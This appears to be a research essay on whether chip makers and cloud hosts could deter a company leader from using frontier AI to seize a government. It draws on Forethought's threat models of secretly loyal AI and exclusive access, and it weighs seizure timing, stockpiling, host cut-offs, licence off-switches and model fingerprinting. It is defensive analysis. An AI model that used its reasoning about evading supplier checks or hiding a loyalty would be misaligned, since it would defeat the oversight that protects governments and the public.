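Nvidia, TSMC and the aircraft lessors lost money because governments made them cut off buyers, and Nvidia has argued against tighter controls throughout. If suppliers themselves wanted to stop someone from overthrowing a government, they would probably check their intermediaries more carefully than they have checked those who supply China.

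### Stockpiles, partial cut-offs and substitutes

Manufacturers use up their stockpiled chips as they build products, so how long a stockpile lasts depends on how many chips they need. Huawei had enough chips for its base stations because it needed few of them, but it needed hundreds of millions for its phones and ran out. A manufacturer with no stockpile can fail quickly. ZTE, a smaller Chinese telecoms company, stopped its main operations within about three weeks of the US banning sales to it in April 2018, and recovered only because the US lifted the ban that summer. DeepSeek's H800s and the airlines' jets were equipment, which isn't used up in this way, so their owners could keep using what they already had when deliveries stopped.

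A supplier that threatens a cut-off in public and carries it out later also gives the customer time to build up a larger fleet. Huawei used a 120-day grace period in 2020 and a four-month delay in 2024 to stock up, which regulators presumably had not intended. Nvidia, with a year of orders waiting, could prevent this by refusing to bring deliveries forward, but a customer could still try to buy from someone else.

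A partial cut-off takes effect slowly and can look like a failure after a year. The US took four years, from October 2022 to November 2026, to extend its controls from selling chips to renting them abroad, and smuggling continues. During that time the controls seem to have limited Chinese labs' chip supply much more than the quality of their models. The effects were also delayed in Russia, where airlines kept most of their jets flying in the first year and the sharpest reported rise in malfunctions came in the fourth.

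Substitutes took longer to develop than any AI company's lead is likely to last. Huawei needed almost three years to release a high-end phone with a Chinese-made processor, even though SMIC already had a foundry and the processor only had to be good enough for a phone. Six years after being cut off, Huawei still makes a twenty-fifth as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and after four years Russia has no airliner of its own to replace its Boeings. A twofold lead in computing power would disappear in about eight months if a rival kept growing at the world's recent rate. A lab that lost access to TSMC's chips could not expect to find a new source in time to keep such a lead, so it would have to rely on the chips it already had or could still get from other owners.

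## What this means for a leader who seizes control near the frontier

A company that lost its chip suppliers would gradually lose its ability to compete for customers. But a leader using the company's chips to take over a state might need them for only a few weeks, in which case a cancelled order would not affect the takeover. The suppliers' power to deter such a leader therefore depends on how long the seizure takes and what the leader wants afterwards.

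### What Forethought says about company leaders

Forethought's 2025 report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about AI far more capable than 2025 systems, able to outdo top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It describes three risks. AI workers might openly obey one leader ("singular loyalty"). Their builders might give them a hidden loyalty that the institutions using them cannot detect ("secret loyalty"). Or a few people might have powerful AI that nobody else can use ("exclusive access").

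Company leaders can get exclusive access most easily. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects companies to withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and even from most employees. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get privileged access to their company's next system and eventually use it to consolidate power.

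*The Coup That Arrived Early*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this warning began to apply when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. Anthropic did have an ability that most others lacked. But it gave dozens of outsiders access, which is very different from a few executives using a model in secret, and two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

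In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate as 10% over 30 years.

Forethought's safeguards start with rules, such as requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Technical measures would enforce the rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and security would have to hold even against senior executives. To spread power, Forethought also wants AI capabilities shared among several institutions, outsiders told how much computing power goes to each use, and military AI bought from more than one company.

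The list doesn't include a refusal by chip suppliers, though two of the recommendations come close. Forethought would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, and it suggests supporting the chip supply chain in several countries so that no single country makes all the decisions. Both would preserve some of the suppliers' leverage. Davidson doesn't discuss suppliers as a check in the AXRP interview either. He told 80,000 Hours that the cost of chips limits the race to a handful of companies.

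The deterrence argument seems to have no detailed published defence or rebuttal. The nearest thing to a defence is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that governing computing power is a good way to govern AI because the most capable models depend on it. But the paper is mainly about what governments could do with control over computing power. It doesn't follow that chip companies could use such control against someone who was taking over the government.

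### How the durations compare

Let *S* be the length of the seizure, *A* the time before a refusal by suppliers stops the company's fleet from growing, and *L* the time the fleet then stays ahead of its strongest rival. The rival catches up before the seizure is over only if

S > A + L

The best case for suppliers is a seizure that is public from the first day. In that case, a reasonable guess is that they would need three weeks to decide and act, based on how quickly they restricted Chinese tenants in November 2026. Hardware already shipped would keep coming online for another one to three months, so *A* is about two to four months. A twofold lead in computing power lasts six to eight months, depending on how fast the rival grows, so the rival would draw level between seven months and a year after the seizure began. If the company started only 10% ahead, as OpenAI was of Google DeepMind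 at the end of 2025, the rival would draw level in two and a half to five months.

The length of a seizure varies far more than that. In the AXRP interview, Davidson contrasts abrupt military coups with executive coups, in which a head of state removes checks and balances one after another. His main example of the second kind is Venezuela, where the process took many years. Coups led by companies have hardly any precedent. The closest he offers is the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country where it did business.

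A company leader would probably prepare for a long time and act openly only at the end, so suppliers might have only three weeks to respond to a plan that took three years. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A supplier that sees only orders, payments and perhaps temperature readings would have even less evidence than the company's own staff.

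### How many AI workers a fixed fleet could run

A leader who can't get more chips can still use the existing ones, but how much work they can do depends heavily on their age. In Nvidia's AgentPerf results, an H200 runs 1.4 coding agents and a GB300 runs 57.5. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, somewhat smaller than the 1.4 million SpaceX had in mid-2026, could consist of about 400,000 GB300s.

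| Fleet | Chips | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| All H200s | 1,000,000 | 1.4 million |
| Half the computing power from each | 500,000 H200s and 200,000 GB300s | 12 million |
| All GB300s | 400,000 | 23 million |

These agents run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the benchmark's slowest service level, for which Artificial Analysis requires at least three quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens per second, or roughly 900 words a minute. The other levels require 60 and 180 tokens per second, so the fleet could run fewer agents at those speeds. A larger model would also reduce the number of agents. If a frontier lab's best model needed ten times as much computing per agent, the fleet could run between 140,000 and 2.3 million.

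Forethought counts AI workers differently, by comparing chips with the human brain. It assumes that an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and does useful work 40% of the time, and that a brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. A million H100s would then equal

10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²⁰ operations per second

or between 8,000 and 80 million brains. The AgentPerf figures fall inside that very wide range. Forethought thinks the lower estimates for the brain are more plausible, which would mean more workers. It also notes that AI can work all 8,760 hours of a year, almost five times as many as an average American employee.

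Forethought's best-known estimate is that an AI company could run millions or billions of human-level workers by 2030. That assumes the company has 100 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times as many as in this example. It could get that many only if suppliers kept delivering for years. Suppliers therefore have leverage over the most extreme version of Forethought's scenario, but much less over a seizure that needs a million workers.

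The number of AI workers would hardly fall during a seizure. If 3% of the chips failed each year, 94% would still work after two years. Better software could more than make up for the failed chips. Artificial Analysis saw the set-ups for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro improve almost daily after the model's release.

### Why many workers are not control of a country

A fleet of H200s could run as many agents as the United States has active-duty troops, about 1.3 million. These agents write software and analyse documents, but they cannot occupy a building or arrest anyone, and officials have no legal duty to obey them. Davidson points out that an AI system can advise a government office but lacks the authority to act in the office's place. An outsider also cannot simply put their own AI into the government's military robots.

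Power also depends on what people expect each other to do. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they think will win. A coup can therefore succeed with very few people. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 soldiers removed the president. A coup can also fail later if people don't cooperate. Davidson mentions Ghana's military, which took power but handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

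Both examples suggest a weaker link between chips and power. If 60 soldiers can bring down a government because the rest of the army stays in barracks, a leader may not need more chips to do the same. If millions of people refuse to work for the new ruler, even a great many AI workers might not be enough to replace them until AI can also do physical jobs.

Davidson expects this to change as armies automate, because robots lack soldiers' reluctance to fire on fellow citizens. He suggests that weapons makers have never used their own jets to take over a country partly because they need military pilots and partly because several companies supply each army. If one company's AI designed most weapons and fully autonomous machines operated them, neither obstacle would remain. But he thinks it might be too hard to make hundreds of different military systems loyal to one company, because each would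 run on specialised software, and contractors and the military would check the designs. Those checks protect against a company leader however many chips the company has.

### A seizure that lasts weeks

Suppose the open part of a seizure takes six weeks and suppliers stop shipments after three. At OpenAI's average pace in 2025, hardware already on its way would add about 150,000 H100-equivalents during those six weeks. At a failure rate of 3% a year, a fleet of a million chips would lose only about 3,500. Even at IBM's highest failure rate, 5% a month, it would lose 7%. A rival whose computing power grows fourfold a year would gain 17%. The leader would probably finish with more computing power than at the start, and with almost the same position relative to rivals.

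Chip makers acting alone provide almost no deterrence against a quick seizure. Their threat to cancel future orders has no effect during the seizure, and it would matter little to the leader afterwards. A leader who failed would face prison or worse and would not care much about cancelled orders, while success would bring control of a government, which has ways of getting chips that no company has. Hosts could be a stronger deterrent because they can shut off rented chips within a day.

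A fast seizure needs the right conditions beforehand, such as loyal AI in the armed forces, and creating them could take years. The company would depend on its suppliers throughout that time, but it would look like any other successful lab, so the suppliers would keep filling its orders.

### A seizure that lasts two years

Suppose a seizure takes two years, suppliers discover it after three months, and the company's fleet stops growing three months later. If the company had 10% of the world's AI computing power when its fleet stopped growing, it would have 2.2% by the end of the seizure, assuming that each year 9% of its chips failed and everyone else's computing power grew 2.6-fold. A rival that had been half its size would then have 2.4 times as much computing power as the company. The government, other labs and foreign states could all use their added computing power against the leader.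 Better software would offset the company's lost share only if its methods improved far faster than everyone else's.

Few leaders would start a two-year seizure if they expected this, so in this case the threat is a deterrent. But that depends on suppliers discovering the seizure early. If they found out only after 18 months and the fleet stopped growing at month 21, the company would still have 7.9% of the world's computing power at the end.

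Slow seizures are the least likely to be discovered early, because each step can look like ordinary business or politics. A company might win a defence contract, replace some of its researchers with AI or lobby for a law that hurts its competitors. In Davidson's account of executive coups, a head of state acts openly and gives a legal reason for each step. Nvidia would have to decide which step justified cutting off one of its largest customers. If it waited for proof, the seizure might be nearly complete by the time it acted.

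A supplier's threat to withhold chips is most useful against a plan that is slow and needs more chips than the leader has. Forethought briefly describes one such plan, in which an AI company outgrows the rest of the economy until it controls most of a country's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. That would take a vast number of chips over many years. But suppliers would profit from every order and might never see a reason to stop selling.

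### When a seizure succeeds and then needs to grow

A leader who had captured the US government would no longer have to rely on one company's fleet. If the world's total of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach 52 million, and the American share of 72% would be about 37 million. The leader could try to take over all of them, including rival labs' chips. SpaceX's fleet would be less than a twentieth of that total.

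The new ruler could also force American suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the memory maker Micron, to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets a president require companies to put certain government orders first, and a ruler who ignored the courts could go much further.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers might sell the most advanced chips first, or eventually only, to a joint project of the United States and its allies. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. Whoever captured that project would have priority for new chips from the start, and suppliers would have given up their other frontier customers.

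A ruler who forced Nvidia to cooperate would still not get many chips if foreign companies refused. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. TSMC has a plant in Arizona and Intel has American factories, but both rely on ASML's machines, parts and engineers. The ruler might keep seized plants running for some time, much as Russian airlines kept their Boeings flying, but could not quickly build enough new plants.

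If every new chip went to the rest of the world and production kept growing at the same rate, other countries together would have more computing power than the United States in less than five months. In practice it would take longer, because other countries would have to find the money, buildings and electricity for chips that American companies had planned to install, and some production would stop without American help.

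Foreign suppliers would also find it hard to keep refusing. Advanced foundries depend on American technology, and the US government used that dependence to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. A captured US government could threaten to cut off TSMC's other customers too. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American companies, and Taiwan relies on American military support against China. The Netherlands and South Korea are American allies with a lot to lose as well. The suppliers might refuse to deal with the new ruler for a few months and then accept whatever terms they could get, particularly if resistance inside the United States had collapsed.

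So the threat of a foreign refusal is serious, but a leader could reasonably doubt that it would last. How much it deters depends on what the leader wants. Let *p* be the leader's chance of success, *V* the value the leader puts on success and *C* the cost of failure. An attempt is worthwhile to the leader if

p·V > (1 − p)·C, or p > C / (V + C)

With *V* = 10 and *C* = 5, the leader would need at least a 33% chance of success. If losing foreign chips reduced the value of success to 6, the leader would need 45%. The threat of losing those chips would then deter a leader who saw a 40% chance of success, but not one who saw a 60% chance.

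A leader who planned to rule for decades, compete with China and replace much of the workforce with AI might lose a large part of *V*, but one who expected a quick and final victory would lose very little. The second leader might believe AI would soon design better chips and build the factories to make them, or that 37 million H100-equivalents were already enough to control the country. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective and eventually replace even the ruler's closest allies, and a ruler who believed this would see less need to please anyone abroad.

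### Building up chips first

A leader who expected a cut-off could try to get more chips before seizing control. Suppliers would see the large orders but might not find them suspicious, because frontier labs already buy or rent as much computing as they can get. OpenAI quadrupled its fleet in 2025, and no one suspected it of planning to seize control. TSMC likewise thought Huawei's stockpiling might be ordinary demand.

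A company could stockpile enough chips for a short seizure much more easily than for a long one. To keep up for two years without new chips against a rival whose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it would have to start with about eight times the rival's computing power, allowing for 9% of its chips failing each year. Against a rival the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, that means 14 million H100-equivalents, or about 70% of all those sold by then. Suppliers would notice an order that large, and factories could not fill it. Keeping up for six months takes only 1.7 times the rival's computing power, a lead the company could build within a year by growing somewhat faster than its rival.

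Waiting for more chips also gives rivals time to buy their own and gives employees or auditors more time to discover the plan. Davidson gives the example of a company that trains a secretly loyal model and then has to worry that someone will test a stored copy with better methods five years later. Early stockpiling therefore helps most with short seizures, which suppliers could barely affect anyway.

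### A short lead and the pressure to act early

Frontier labs are so close in capability that a company whose fleet stopped growing could lose its lead within weeks. That prospect helps deter a leader who would need a long time to seize control, but it could also persuade a leader who was already considering a seizure to start before the lead was gone.

Whether a leader could succeed despite a chip cut-off depends largely on how fast AI improves without new chips. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research as in the previous three years. If that happened, a lab could gain a decisive advantage while shipments from before the cut-off were still arriving. The estimate leaves a 60% chance of slower progress, and a leader couldn't be sure beforehand which would happen.

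Acting early would mean using weaker AI. The coups Forethought describes need AI much more capable than that of 2025, and some also need armies that have already automated. A leader who started too soon might have millions of coding agents but no realistic way to take power. The suppliers' threat could therefore force the leader to choose between acting before the AI was good enough and waiting until rivals had caught up. This obstacle disappears if AI becomes good enough while the company is still ahead.

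Suppliers therefore have to be careful with partial measures. If Nvidia merely slowed deliveries on suspicion, an innocent company would lose business, while a guilty leader would learn of the suspicion and still have all the installed chips. A complete halt, coordinated with the company's hosts, would be less likely to provoke an attempt that could succeed, but it would do far more damage if the suspicion was wrong.

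Many possible offenders may be less determined than this, since Forethought expects a lot of them to be opportunists who would consider a coup only if they found themselves able to carry one out. Even a modest risk of losing future chips might deter some of them. But a leader with exclusive access to excellent AI could use it to estimate how long the installed chips would last, and the estimate would probably be better than the suppliers' own. A threat that relied on the leader overestimating it would then fail.

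### Extending leverage to installed chips

Three kinds of measure could give outsiders more control over chips that a company already uses.

| Measure | What it could stop | When it could start | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing chips among hosts | Each host's share, within a day | Now, for labs that rent | Less efficient training and more power for cloud companies |
| Contract terms | Chips in a host's building | With new or renewed contracts | Disputes and wrongful suspensions |
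| Licence-based off-switches | Licensed chips in any building, within days | About 2028, for new chips | Key-holders could shut down any company |

Dividing a lab's chips among several hosts makes it less likely that every host fails to act. Suppose each host has a 70% chance of cutting off a leader who is seizing power. With one host, the leader has a 30% chance of keeping all the chips. With four hosts that decide independently and hold equal shares, that chance falls below 1%, and the leader has a 92% chance of losing at least half. But the chance of losing all of them also falls, from 70% to 24%. Real hosts would watch each other, so they might all act or all hesitate.

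A lab with four hosts would have to split large training runs across sites or shrink them, and protect its models in more places. It would also depend more on companies that are already very powerful. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the need for computing power has pushed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with cloud companies, and that this leaves Amazon, Microsoft and Google best placed to win the AI race.

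The larger problem is that Google, Meta and SpaceX own their data centres. Dividing their chips would take a law separating AI development from hosting, which these companies would fight hard. Forethought recommends the milder step of encouraging separate companies to adapt models and sell access to them, so that no single company controls the whole chain.

Better contracts would cost much less. A lab and its host could agree that the host may suspend service if a court or an independent panel finds strong evidence of an attempted seizure. Lenders could promise not to treat such a suspension as a default, which would remove one reason a host like CoreWeave might hesitate. The panel would have to be quick and hard to intimidate, and a lab would want compensation for a wrongful suspension. Contracts would not stop a leader who controlled the data center, and they would do little against one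 who controlled the courts unless the host was willing to defy court orders.

Only off-switches would let outsiders disable chips in a leader's own data centre. If the chips needed a new licence every week, the key-holders could threaten to withhold it even during a six-week seizure, provided that they recognised the seizure in time. But the keys would also give power to their holders, or to a president who could pressure enough of them.

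Contract terms seem worth adopting now, since they cost little and cover most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Requiring labs to spread their chips among hosts is harder to justify, although regulators could at least discourage a lab from moving all its chips into buildings it controls. Off-switches are worth developing, but it would be reckless to install them widely before deciding who holds the keys and how to protect those people.

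All three depend on somebody noticing the seizure, so measures that expose it earlier would make each more useful. Forethought wants companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI, for what, and with how much computing. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested chips that check whether a company is running the model it says it is. Davidson liked the idea and described how it might work. The company would take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, auditors would test the model and keep a copy, and the chips would regularly compare the running version with the fingerprint. A mismatch could reveal that someone had altered the model after the tests. This check would be harder to apply in research, where a lab changes its models all the time, and a leader might keep a disloyal model there as long as possible.
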